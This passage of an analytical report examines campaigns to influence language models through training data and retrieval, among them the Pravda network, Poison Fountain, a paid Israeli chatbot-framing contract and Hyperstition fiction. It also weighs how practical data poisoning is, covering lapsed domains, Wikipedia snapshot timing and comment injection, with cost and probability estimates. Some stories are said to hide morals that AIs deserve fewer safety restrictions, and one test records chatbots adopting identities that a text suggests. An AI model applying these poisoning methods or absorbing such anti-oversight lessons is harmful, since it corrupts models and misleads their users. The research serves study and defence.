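Later research supports both. ISD found 919 outside sites that linked to Pravda articles between July 2024 and July 2025. Its analysts reviewed one page from each of the 303 English-language sites and judged that 81% treated the Pravda article as credible. Thirty-four of the sites that did so had more than a million visits a month. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia contributors using the network as a source. So the articles do reach people, mostly through other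 publications, and counting visits to the network's own pages leaves those readers out.

The network also gets around sanctions. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes it as one way content from banned Russian media continues to circulate. Poor page design doesn't interfere with that purpose. A contractor paid by the article would also have little reason to fix the scrolling, though nobody has published evidence about how TigerWeb earns its money.

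One would expect low readership from LLM grooming, but also from a search campaign, a scheme to evade sanctions or carelessness, so it doesn't prove an intention to influence model training. The mass copying fits a search campaign better than an attempt to influence training, since developers can remove copies from their training data. The people running the network may not know or care about this, however.

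DFRLab has become more confident, and its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes the network as "almost certainly" intended to shape the responses of language models. The report shows that the English-language site gives crawlers a full directory of its pages, which helps to explain why copies turn up in Common Crawl. A site that wants to rank well in ordinary search results has good reason to provide the same directory, but it is still some evidence of intent, because some propaganda sites are hard to crawl. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media, built many sites whose articles load only through scripts, so Common Crawl saves empty pages, and the sites' designers were probably not thinking about training data.

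Some doubt the whole idea of grooming. Writing for UTS (2025), the media researcher Alena Radina asks whether the alarm is a moral panic. An Al Jazeera article, as Pulse-Z reports, argues that chatbots cite Pravda pages mainly on subjects where little else exists, known as data voids. If this is right, chatbots' answers show that the campaign has had little success, but it could still have been an attempt at grooming. Nina Jankowicz, who heads ASP, accepts part of the point about gaps. She told the British parliament that the network was filling the space left by shrinking coverage of Ukraine, and that language models would then cite the network.

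### A propagandist who claims the motive

The clearest statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016 and has about 300 websites of his own, according to NewsGuard. In January 2025 he told a conference of Russian officials in Moscow that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Decoder quotes him as saying that more diverse material has more influence on training. He also boasted that his sites had already "infected" about 35% of the world's artificial intelligence.

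Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT—it's run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025) connects Dougan with Storm-1516, a covert network that spreads invented news stories. Recorded Future (2025), which also calls the network CopyCop, counted more than 300 new sites in the first nine months of 2025, including fictional news outlets and an invented fact-checking organisation. Unlike the Pravda sites, these sites make up their own stories. Sites in Portal Kombat have repeated some of these stories, and chatbots have picked up at least one from Pravda pages.

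This shows that at least one person in Russian propaganda, Dougan, thinks about training data, and that his stories pass through the Pravda network. The people who run the network may not share his plan. Dougan denies any ties to the Russian government, and he may have wanted to impress the officials he was addressing. Nobody can check his 35% figure because he did not explain what counts as infected.

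The evidence makes it likely that the people behind the Pravda network want machines to find their pages. It is still unproven whether they care about training in particular, as opposed to search and retrieval. Investigators would need internal messages, a contract or testimony from a former employee to settle this.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project that started in January 2026, asks website owners to pass corrupted material to AI crawlers. It announced its motive on the day it appeared. Red Hot Cyber, relying on an article in the technology publication The Register, reports that five people are involved, some of them employees of major AI companies. They are anonymous, and the claim about their jobs comes from The Register's source, who is part of the project.

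The material is computer code with logic errors and other subtle bugs. It looks normal and may run, but gives wrong results in some cases. The organisers hope that models trained on enough of it will write worse code. They promise a "practically endless" supply, but how much of it crawlers have collected depends on how many site owners take part.

The project's organisers, quoted in Futurism, agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and prominent AI critic, that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and in response they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". They don't think regulation can work, because the technology has already spread around the world. One member described the project as a weapon. The evidence of motive is firmer for this campaign than for any other described here, because the organisers state their aim outright and their method is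 consistent with it.

Outsiders sometimes see a different purpose in the project. In *Poison Fountain*, a Hacker News discussion, one commenter took it for a sort of copy protection that gives good data to companies that pay and poisoned data to companies that take it without paying. Another replied that the project's site doesn't read that way. Going by the organisers' stated aims, the second commenter is right, because a company that paid every writer in full would still be a target.

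People raise several objections to the project:

- It may not reach any model. Futurism doubts that many site owners will join, and thinks developers may be able to filter the material out. The organisers have made this easier by going public, because a developer can study the same material that site owners receive.
- It could hurt bystanders. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage. If the plan worked, the first victims would be people who used the faulty code, including some who share the organisers' fears about AI.
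- It may not slow anyone down. A Hacker News commenter could see no way in which the leading developers would give up. Another answered that even a temporary setback would gain time for more serious action.

Poison Fountain's supporters draw on Anthropic's 250-document result, but it is weak evidence of how much poisoned data the project would need. That result concerned a backdoor with a rare trigger. Poison Fountain aims to make a model write worse code for everyone, and its bugs have to compete with a huge amount of working code on the same subjects.

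Coverage since the launch contains no evidence that the project has affected any model. TechRadar discusses possible effects on future versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Even if a model became worse at coding, the decline would be hard to attribute to the project, because developers change many things between versions.

### Contracts to change what chatbots say

Governments and companies can also pay for influence over chatbots. ASP describes a growing industry that does for language models what search engine optimisation does for search results. Most of the industry's customers want to promote a product. A contract on behalf of Israel is unusually well documented because American law requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register and file their agreements with the Department of Justice.

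Clock Tower X, a firm led by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered on 18 September 2025. According to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025), the work was worth $6 million, came through the advertising company Havas and was to run until the end of that year. Responsible Statecraft reports that at least 80% of the content had to suit Generation Z audiences on TikTok, YouTube, podcasts and similar outlets, and that the firm had to aim for at least 50 million impressions a month. It also reports that the firm agreed to provide "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

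Nobody outside the deal can be sure what that last phrase means. Responsible Statecraft interprets it as a plan to create websites that models will train on, and Ynet's *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels* gives a similar interpretation. But the wording fits retrieval at least as well, and new pages reach released models so slowly that a contract due to end in December would have been a poor way to influence training. The other terms also suggest a focus on search. Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* reports that they include monthly search engine optimisation campaigns, and Red Hot Cyber's *Feed Wars* (2025) reports that the firm planned to use MarketBrew AI, a commercial optimisation platform.

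The contract is good evidence of what Israel was paying for, but not of what it received. The later documentation is more extensive than usual. Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, counts roughly 100 filings from Clock Tower X after its registration, and Drop Site values the contract at $46.5 million. Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was using websites to influence search results and chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, and defended doing so openly.

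Drop Site also tested some chatbots. When its reporters asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, it answered "Yes" and listed one of Parscale's sites, Allyvia, as its top source. Microsoft Copilot also cited his sites. So Clock Tower X delivered websites that at least two chatbots found. Both chatbots linked to live pages, so this was retrieval, and the test provides no evidence that any model has trained on the sites. It also doesn't show that Allyvia caused Perplexity's answer, which might have been the same without it.

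The contract measures the firm's success by "sentiment movement" among the people its content reaches. That measure also would not show whether the campaign influenced chatbots, because young Americans' opinions of Israel could change after a TikTok video, a podcast or the news, without a chatbot playing any part.

Each of Parscale's sites carries a statement at the bottom that Clock Tower X distributes the material on behalf of the State of Israel. This makes the sites more open than the Pravda network by the test of whether a plan depends on the curator's ignorance, though the Washington Examiner calls them front websites. But if text extraction removes the footer, a page may enter a training set without the disclosure that human readers see.

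### Aims, volume and effect

The evidence about motive differs between campaigns. The people behind Poison Fountain published theirs. Clock Tower X had to file a contract and could face legal trouble if the filing were false. For the Pravda network, investigators have to infer the motive from the design of the sites, which could serve several purposes. Clear evidence of motive doesn't show that a campaign worked. Poison Fountain has the clearest aim but no known result. The Pravda network has put a great deal of text where crawlers can find it, though its aim remains in dispute. A model could absorb that text even if the publishers cared only about search rankings.

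Many of the people who describe these campaigns benefit from making them sound powerful. Dougan was speaking to possible patrons, a contractor wants its client to renew, and an organisation that warns about disinformation gets more attention for reporting that a campaign succeeded than that it was attempted. ASP's projection came to be repeated as 3.6 million articles inside AI systems, which shows how easily a campaign's effect can be exaggerated without anyone inventing a number.

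Even with an accurate count of the articles a campaign published, investigators can't tell how many reached a model or changed it. To find out, they have to search the archives and training sets for the pages, then test models trained on them.

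## Records of open attempts to teach future models

People who openly write for language models usually explain why, so their motives are far easier to establish than those behind the Pravda network. Some are individual writers who want later models to know their work. Others publish fiction in bulk to give models an example of a well-behaved AI, or promote one value, such as concern for animals. Their plans and output are well documented, but there is very little evidence about whether their work has changed any model that the public uses.

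### Writers who count models as readers

Much of the debate goes back to Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on AI. In his 2024 post *You Should Write More Online*, he argues that people who stop publishing for fear of scrapers are erasing their facts, values and preferences from future models. He puts his code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, with plenty of documentation and examples, so that models will become more useful for the work he gives them. His larger reason for wanting to be in the training data depends on a forecast that later models will learn mostly from text that earlier models wrote. If they do, whatever gets in early could influence all of them.

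When a conversation turns to what it is like to be a language model, some models apparently take on a mentor character called "Gwern", which is some evidence that Gwern's writing has influenced them. Janus, another pseudonymous writer on AI, traces this character to Gwern's early essays about GPT-3. That is plausible, but other people's writing about Gwern may have contributed as much as his own essays.

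The economist Tyler Cowen brought the idea to newspaper readers in *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening* (Cowen, 2025). He says he uses language models at least ten times as much as Google and expects other people to do the same, so a writer who persuades a model even slightly gains influence over everyone who asks it questions. He advises writers to make their work free to read and to be nice to AIs. He reasons that AIs have learned human norms of returning favours and might pass on the ideas of people who treat them as important, though he admits that this is conjecture.

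Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, identifies three aims of writing for AI and has doubts about all of them. One is to pass on knowledge. He is glad when ChatGPT refers people to his old posts, but he expects that within a few years models will review the evidence as well as he can, without his help.

Another aim is to persuade models of one's beliefs. Alexander imagines writing a good argument for atheism. AI companies train their models to be neutral about religion, and he expects that training to outweigh anything in the web text. Without that training, a model might average everything people have written about God, and his essay would have little effect. Or it might reason about the question independently, and a superintelligence's reasoning would go far beyond his essay. The essay would matter only if models formed beliefs in some way between these two, and he doesn't know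 of a theory that predicts this.

Alexander's example of religion is especially unfavourable, since few subjects have more competing text. An essay on a question that hardly anyone has written about would have a better chance of influencing a model, because distinctive text has an advantage in training. Alexander's point about companies applies to such an essay only if the companies notice the subject and care about it.

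The remaining aim is for models to know a writer well enough to recreate them. Cowen says writing for AI is probably the best chance of intellectual immortality, and suggests publishing on many subjects and including one's feelings. Alexander finds the prospect creepy. He hates AI imitations of his style, and doubts that a copy would be him, because different people can share a style and a set of opinions. Dan Kagan-Kans, in *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* (The American Scholar, October 2025), compares the hope to Pascal's wager, in which a small effort might earn an endless reward. He adds that, by the same reasoning, anyone who would hate to be recreated should stop writing altogether.

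Kagan-Kans thinks the argument about influence depends on whether that influence compounds or fades. An idea that enters the training data now might grow stronger with each generation of models, as Gwern hopes. Or models might rely less on human text as they improve, which would leave what the alignment researcher Adam Scholl calls an "uninspiring amount of influence". Neither offers measurements. Kagan-Kans leans towards writing anyway, for much the same reason that people vote in elections their own vote won't decide.

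In *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke makes a narrower case that doesn't depend on superintelligence. He defends writing for AIs only as a way to spread ideas. He wants other engineers to come across his views on how large technology companies work, and doesn't mind whether they get them from his blog or a chatbot. His example is "glue work", a term Tanya Reilly popularised in a talk about the under-rewarded coordination that holds teams together. When Goedecke asked GPT-5 about coordination work, it used her term straight away.

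Many people had discussed Reilly's idea in their own words, and deduplication doesn't remove such repetition. Her success therefore suggests that a writer can best reach models by persuading many people to talk about an idea. Goedecke tells writers to publish more, stay outside paywalls and avoid pages that need scripts to load, but he doesn't recommend any special style.

He also rejects Cowen's advice about being nice, because a model doesn't consciously choose which training text to draw on. He is right about training, where praise for AI gives a text no extra weight. Cowen's guess is a little more plausible for retrieval, where a model may have to select from several pages, but Cowen cites no test of it.

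### Fiction as training data

Aaron Silverbook wanted to change what models learn about AI itself. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he worries that people keep writing stories in which AI betrays humanity, and that models build their idea of themselves from those stories. One of his examples is a story by Gwern. Researchers use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the hypothesis that models behave badly partly because their training text describes AI behaving badly. Silverbook's project is called Hyperstition AI, after a word for a story that helps to bring about what it describes. In *Machining Friction*, rhorst traces the word to the philosopher Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit.

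Silverbook planned to outweigh the bad examples, and he roughly estimated how much text that would take. He put a training set at about a trillion words, perhaps a billion of them fiction about AI. If the AI misbehaves in 70% of that fiction, there are 700 million words of bad examples and 300 million of good ones. A language model could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so about 3,000 books, costing roughly $7,000, would double the amount of good examples. Writing 5,000 books would bring the good examples to 800 million words, slightly more than the bad ones.

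The figures are guesses, as he makes clear, and they cover only fiction. Models also learn about AI from news reports, research papers and forum arguments, and the novels would not outweigh any of these. Silverbook wrote that any alignment strategy that depends on the internet being nice "is already doomed", but he thought the experiment was cheap enough to try. ACX Grants, the grant programme of Alexander's blog, gave him $5,000 in 2025, although Alexander doubts that writing can shape what AIs believe.

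Aaron Silverbook's first progress report presents 5,000 finished novels. Most retell existing plots with a kind and helpful AI added, including a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has an AI companion who never turns evil. Silverbook borrowed plots because models were bad at ending stories and tended to produce what he calls a "sloploaf". Readers of Astral Codex Ten sent in about 200 suggestions. He got roughly the first 2,000 plots by asking chatbots to summarise popular out-of-copyright books. He took the other 3,000 from WikiPlots, a collection of plot summaries, and added three random storytelling clichés to each book for variety.

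The proposal's web address contains the word "poison", while its title uses the gentler "nudge". The novels don't fit the usual meaning of data poisoning well, because Silverbook published them as a single labelled collection and invited AI companies to experiment with it. He reported that some people at the companies had already started, hoping to find out quickly whether the hypothesis was false. Developers can easily leave out a single collection. They can also train one model with the novels and another without them, which they could hardly do if the same text were scattered across the web.

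Downloading the collection on purpose also has practical advantages. Ettinger and colleagues remove very long documents in their first round of filtering, so a pipeline like theirs might discard a whole novel that a crawler found on one page. A developer who downloads the collection can split the books up and choose when in training to include them.

The obvious objection is that the writing is poor. The educator rhorst, who admires the project's aim, finds the novels not very gripping and suspects that the stories researchers use in training experiments are even duller. But a dull story can still give a model a clear example of good conduct. Low quality matters more if the model learns to write badly from the stories, or if they contain something their publisher overlooked.

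The Unslop contest, which Hyperstition AI ran in 2026, gives some reason to worry about the second possibility. Entrants built systems that wrote short stories with no human editing. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* judges the results to be neither slop nor especially good. Gwern argues that many of the stories are hidden allegories about chatbots, often with the moral that AIs deserve more freedom and fewer safety restrictions. Most of the judges missed this. The Hacker News user "networked" quotes Gwern's remarks in *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*.

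Other readers disagreed. One found no such message in "The Tallyman", about a debt collector bound by rules it can't break. Another agreed that the collector stood for an AI but couldn't find the moral. Gwern replied that the moral is the collector's regret at being unable to show mercy. He may be seeing a pattern that the stories don't contain, since almost any character who has to obey rules can stand for a chatbot. Still, nobody is likely to read 5,000 machine-written novels closely enough to rule out lessons of this kind, and the model that wrote them may have included such lessons without being asked to.

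Silverbook describes his second collection in his next progress report, *Special Persona Training*. The collection has 40,000 stories, each about 10,000 words long, featuring an invented kind of angelic being that is always good to humans. A developer trains a model on the stories and then tells it that it is one of these beings. No existing stories show such a being going mad or betraying anyone, so in theory the model has no bad examples to follow. Each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution. Some principles were awkward to dramatise, because a story against racism needed a racist villain and one about preventing human extinction needed somebody who wanted to cause it.

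Silverbook had planned to call the beings ⟐, until a reader pointed out that a Reddit subculture already used the symbol heavily. Geodesic Research, which ran the training experiment, planned instead to add a new token to the model's vocabulary. The two collections together come to about a billion tokens, and Silverbook says the $5,000 grant covered only a small fraction of the cost.

Geodesic's first results were mildly positive, but blunt, repetitive statements that the beings are good seemed to work better than stories. Silverbook became more pessimistic about using fiction to teach models. He suspects that his stories are too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough to work on models. He also doubts that a model in public use should be told it is an angel, since this could confuse it about what it is. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* estimates that the equivalent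 of one to ten full-time workers are working on how stories about AI affect AI.

### Compassion for animals and digital minds

Some groups have taken up Silverbook's method for other causes. Sentient Futures, which started in 2023 as AI for Animals, works with Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) on a website that generates essays and stories about AI protecting animals and "digital minds", meaning AI systems that might be able to feel. Anyone can type a prompt and get a finished piece without logging in. *Make the future non-human beings deserve ($5k USD in prizes)* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) announced prizes for the texts that score highest on the site's compassion test. Brazilek and Tidmarsh intend to compile the best-scoring texts and offer them openly to AI companies for midtraining.

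They argue that the web has little thoughtful writing about AI and animals, and that existing writing often covers negative subjects such as surveillance, factory automation and dystopian futures. They also doubt that post-training can make models reliably care about other species. Midtraining suits a small collection because each text makes up a much larger share of the data than in pretraining.

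The project is open with AI companies, but the individual texts are less open about their purpose. The web page *Write the Future Sentient Beings Deserve*, apparently a version of the same generator, says that it publishes pieces on the open web to shape training data. It also instructs writers not to mention training data, AI influence or the project in the pieces. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's site runs each text through a filter that corrects common faults of AI writing. A company that receives a labelled package knows what it has, but a story collected from the web by a crawler looks like ordinary fiction, and the curator isn't told its purpose.

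Another contest, *Hyperstition for Animals*, offered $100 each for ten essays written without AI help and let people enter as often as they liked. The organisers spoke of "flooding the open web" with arguments for animals, but a contest with $1,000 in total prizes was unlikely to produce that much text. Machine-written text can also be hard to publish. LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, automatically rejected *Make the future non-human beings deserve ($5k in prizes)*, a copy of the announcement, because it bans text that a language model helped to write.

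CaML and Sentient Futures also hosted the Hyperstition for Good competition and collected its six winning stories in a dataset for research and model training. In one of them, *Hyperstition for Good winner*, an AI that runs a goat farm in the south of France deeply impresses an inspector who arrived suspicious. The AI has a licence for 340 goats but keeps only 112, because it wants to be 95% confident that every goat is actively enjoying life. When it can't tell whether the kids of first-time mothers are playing a little less than usual, it stops breeding those mothers.

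The story is gentle, and its AI is admirably honest about what it doesn't know. But a dairy farmer who asked a chatbot for advice might be dismayed to hear that she should get rid of two-thirds of her herd. Some animal rights campaigners would have the opposite objection, because the goats still give milk for sale and a vet puts them down at the end of their productive lives. Either critic could reasonably call the story propaganda, and the fact that it is open and well meant doesn't settle which of them is right about how goats should be treated.

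Critics can also ask who chose these people to teach morality to a system that millions of others will use. Alexander once met a well-connected man who planned to train AIs on hundreds of great works of literature and ethics, from the Torah to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Alexander argued against the plan for half an hour. The man was going ahead anyway but offered to add any book Alexander recommended, and Alexander couldn't bring himself to name one.

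Campaigners can fairly answer that nobody elected the people who shape models now either. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite research finding that existing training data already favours humans over other species, so leaving it alone isn't neutral. Goedecke expects that if outsiders ever succeed in shaping models' beliefs, AI companies will take over the process and choose whatever beliefs suit them. Outsiders who offer a collection openly at least have to persuade a company before they can influence its users, while those who post unlabelled stories across the web don't.

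The models that campaigners use to write their texts also influence what those texts teach. The person who entered the goat story disclosed that Claude wrote almost all of it. A later model trained on the story would learn partly from the campaigners and partly from what Anthropic had taught Claude about animals, caution and good prose.

### A test of the compassion score

The score determines which texts win prizes and which ones Brazilek and Tidmarsh offer to AI companies. It comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model made by Meta, which represents text internally as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Brazilek and Tidmarsh use a direction in those numbers associated with compassion. A tool of this kind usually bases the score on the dot product h · v of a hidden state h and the direction v, which grows as the hidden state extends further in that direction. Brazilek and Tidmarsh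 describe the score as a supplement to human judgement.

An independent researcher, Contreras Malagón, tested the site and found it easy to fool. The topic filter rejected one prompt, then accepted the same idea in different words. Another user had submitted an identical paragraph at least nine times, and the site accepted every copy. The second-highest text on the leaderboard was 251 words long and kept repeating words such as "compassion" and "suffering" without any concrete images, which is fairly good evidence that vocabulary raises the score.

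Contreras Malagón also makes the stronger claim that the texts with the highest scores change models' behaviour least. The test used seven texts: four from the generator, the top entry on the leaderboard and two by Contreras Malagón. Three chatbots (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude and Copilot) received them under 21 conditions that varied in framing, earlier conversation and follow-up questions. The test measured "displacement", in which a chatbot drops its usual priorities to keep up an identity that the text suggests. Gemini was the most susceptible, and Claude resisted every time.

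| Text | Score | Main response reported for Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard's top entry | 50.16 | Joined in slightly, but stayed mostly outside the story |
| Personal narrative | 37.39 | Accepted the identity passively |
| Academic essay | 37.07 | Treated it as speculation, or took on the identity fully, depending on the earlier conversation |
| Poetic text | 32.78 | Partly displaced |
| Journalistic text | 25.23 | Joined in slightly, but stayed mostly outside the story |
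| Contreras Malagón's liturgical piece | 21.98 | Accepted the identity passively |
| Contreras Malagón's story about animal testing | 20.63 | Partly or fully displaced |

The results don't support a steady inverse relationship. The two lowest-scoring texts had very different effects, and the journalistic text had about the same effect as the top entry with half its score. The evidence for such a relationship comes mainly from the poetic text and the story about animal testing, and Gemini did not receive every text under the same conditions. Contreras Malagón also argues that the score favours machine-written prose, but the only human-written texts in the comparison came from one person.

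Displacement is also a strange measure of success for this project. A chatbot that starts speaking as a grieving machine hasn't become kinder to animals, and a developer would probably consider the change a fault. The animal-testing story's low score is more worrying. In that story, an AI runs poison tests on 200 monkeys to help develop a treatment for children with brain cancer, and refuses to excuse itself for their deaths. If Brazilek and Tidmarsh select by score, they could discard the stories that treat the hardest choices seriously.

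The larger problem is that Contreras Malagón showed the texts to finished chatbots and did not train any model on them. Like a page found through retrieval, a text in a prompt affects only that conversation. The chatbot also treats the text as something a user supplied, so it may analyse it, play along or offer to edit it. During training, the model has no user to answer and only learns to predict the words. Its reaction in a chat may therefore differ from the effect of training. A poem that prompts a dramatic performance might have almost no effect on the weights, and a story the chatbot dismisses as fiction could still shift them if the model trained on thousands like it.

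Testing whether the score picks the wrong texts would require training copies of the same model separately on equal amounts of high-scoring, low-scoring and randomly chosen texts, then asking each copy questions about animals that none of the texts covered.

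## Measurements of how much planted text reaches training corpora

Planted text has to get into a training set before it can affect a model. The inclusion probability is the chance that text an outsider tries to place on a web page ends up in a finished training set. Researchers long assumed that an attacker already controlled some of the data, and did not study how the attacker gained that control. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker could get anything into the data.

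### Lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Publishers of large image datasets often can't distribute the images because of copyright, privacy or storage costs, so they release a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the images. Some of the domain names later expire, and anyone who buys one can change the images that later users download. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the person who made the list and the person who uses it see different images at the same address.

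By buying lapsed domains, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the image collection LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures, for $60 a year or less. The same amount would have bought control of the same share of COYO-700M, another image collection. COYO-700M took nearly a year to gather, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its pictures were already on lapsed domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total.

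To find out whether people still downloaded such collections, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each of ten collections and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but returned an error message each time instead of a picture. They also checked two collections for signs that someone had already used this attack and found none. The makers of six collections have since published hashes of the original files, which let users detect a swapped picture.

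Most training text for language models is safe from this attack. Common Crawl distributes saved copies of pages, so buying a lapsed domain does not change the copies it already has. The new owner can only publish something there and wait for the crawler to save it, as any site owner would.

Carlini and colleagues' other attack, which they call frontrunning, targets text. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live site, so developers download the snapshots of the whole encyclopedia that it publishes on a regular schedule. Anyone can edit an article, but volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. If somebody makes a bad edit just before the snapshot software copies the article, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even after volunteers remove it from the site.

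The software copied articles in a predictable order, so the researchers could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. They found that about 32% of reversals on English Wikipedia came more than an hour after the edit. An attacker fails if the edit comes after the software has copied the article, or so early that a volunteer undoes it first. The researchers estimated that, with the timing that best balances these two risks, malicious edits could get into 6.5% of English articles. For Wikipedias in other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Many were easier targets than the English one because they are smaller and the software gets through them at a steadier pace.

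Carlini and colleagues made no edits to test this. They expect limits on editing speed and blocks on abusive users to keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. However, the estimate allows only one try per article, and someone who cared about a single article could keep trying.

The 6.5% figure also applies only to Wikipedia, which makes up a much smaller share of training data than it once did. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model. It accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3, according to Graf and colleagues. Poisoning 6.5% of the Wikipedia documents would affect about one in 23,000 documents in Dolma 3.

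### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues looked for a way into the rest of the web and chose public comments. The attacker can't know which comments a crawler will collect or which pages a developer will keep, so the researchers estimated a probability. Their method, HalfLife, splits it into three factors:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

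The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor covers only the pages that passed the earlier steps. P(injectable) is the chance that a page accepts comments, P(captured) is the chance that the planted comment remains after text extraction, and P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters.

To estimate P(injectable), the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They then planted text in archived copies of pages, because posting it on real sites could have harmed the sites or their users. They replaced the existing comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, extracted the text with Resiliparse, the tool used for Olmo 3, and ran the extracted pages through the Dolma 3 filters.

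| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The three filters together let through 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5%, of the pages that reach them. The inclusion probability is therefore

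0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the factors multiply to the lower figure.)

An attacker who wants n planted documents in the finished set has to try about n/p pages, where p is the probability that trying a page results in an included document. 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor, and at p = 0.0013 getting that many included would take roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. Most of those pages would have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,400 times.

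A planted comment is seldom the reason a page fails the filters, which judge each page as a whole. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. Removing duplicate documents had no effect, presumably because each planted comment was on a different page.

### How far to trust the 0.13%

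The real figure could be lower, because P(injectable) counts pages where the researchers detected comments, and many of those pages may not let a stranger add one. An appendix breaks down 372,883 pages with comments, evidently from a much bigger sample, since 3.4% of 181,857 is only about 6,200. It lists 84,429 of them, or 23%, as open to people without an account. If the same share holds in the main sample, the inclusion probability drops to about 0.03% and the attacker has to try about 820,000 pages.

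A site may also block automated posts in ways that an archived page doesn't show, as Graf and colleagues acknowledge. They tested posting only on private copies of common website software with default settings. Even when a comment is posted, a moderator may delete it before any crawler copies it.

The calculation also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already fetched. A real comment can be collected only when the crawler returns to the page, which may never happen. HalfLife does not account for this, so its estimate is best read as the chance of inclusion if the crawler revisits the page.

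The estimate also depends on one pipeline, and the figures for the private pipelines at OpenAI and Anthropic could be several times higher or lower. Stripping out comments before filtering would bring the probability close to zero. A careful attacker could raise it by avoiding sites that filters are likely to reject, instead of choosing pages at random.

An attacker would have to comment on every page that accepts comments to affect 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues point out that this percentage is larger than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but the comparison makes the attack sound bigger than it is. The two figures also have different bases, since the first is a share of crawled pages before filtering and the second is a share of what remains afterwards.

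The figure of 250 comes from purpose-written documents, and the same number of short comments under other people's articles might not have the same effect. Changing a model's opinion of Citroën could take far more. Graf and colleagues' training tests, on small models, used planted text that made up at least 0.001% of the tokens. In a mix the size of Olmo 3's, that would be about 59 million tokens, or 1.2 million comments, and an attacker would have to post more than 30 million for that many to survive. This assumes that the effect depends on the share of planted text. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the attacker needs far fewer comments.

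### Advertisements and press releases

Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. Online advertising looks like an easier route into training data, because an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of sites without their owners' approval, but about 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. A script fills the slot when a person opens the page, usually after an instant auction between advertisers, and Common Crawl doesn't run scripts. Most of the other slots were fragments that the researchers couldn't classify, and 0.15% were image banners.

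Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again in a real browser. About 76% of the slots held an advertisement inside an iframe, a separate document that the browser isolates from the surrounding page, so the ad's wording didn't become part of the page's text. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself, but no advertiser had written any of it. Two-thirds of it was topic links that Google generates when nobody buys the slot, and the rest was stray code.

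This result applies only to advertisements that a network places automatically. The researchers left out sponsored articles and other paid material that a site owner publishes directly, which a crawler would save like any other text.

Some paid text, such as the press releases on Glassbridge's sites, does reach Common Crawl. The sites host these releases in ordinary HTML, while the network's own articles load through scripts. DFRLab spot-checked several Glassbridge pages in Common Crawl and found that the archive had saved the press releases properly but none of the article text.

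### Pravda pages in the archive

DFRLab's audit, *Pravda in the pipeline*, also counted articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in Common Crawl. There were 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks the crawler had probably begun to rank the site as more valuable. The links from outside sites that ISD found in the same period may have helped, since such links raise a site's rank.

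The increase is large only because it started from almost nothing. Even if all 40,000 pages were in a single release of two billion, they would make up 0.002% of it. DFRLab calls the number "paltry" by comparison. The site also published new pages much faster than Common Crawl archived them.

DFRLab's count covers only the English-language Pravda site. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) reports more than 15 million articles across the whole network, on 88 sites in 47 languages, so Common Crawl may hold many more Pravda pages than DFRLab counted. English also has more other text to dilute these pages than any other language does.

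DFRLab did not run the 40,000 pages through any filters. If they passed the rule-based and quality filters as often as Graf and colleagues' comment pages did, about 5,400 would remain before duplicates were removed. This is a rough estimate, because news articles may pass more often than pages with comments.

### State media in filtered training sets

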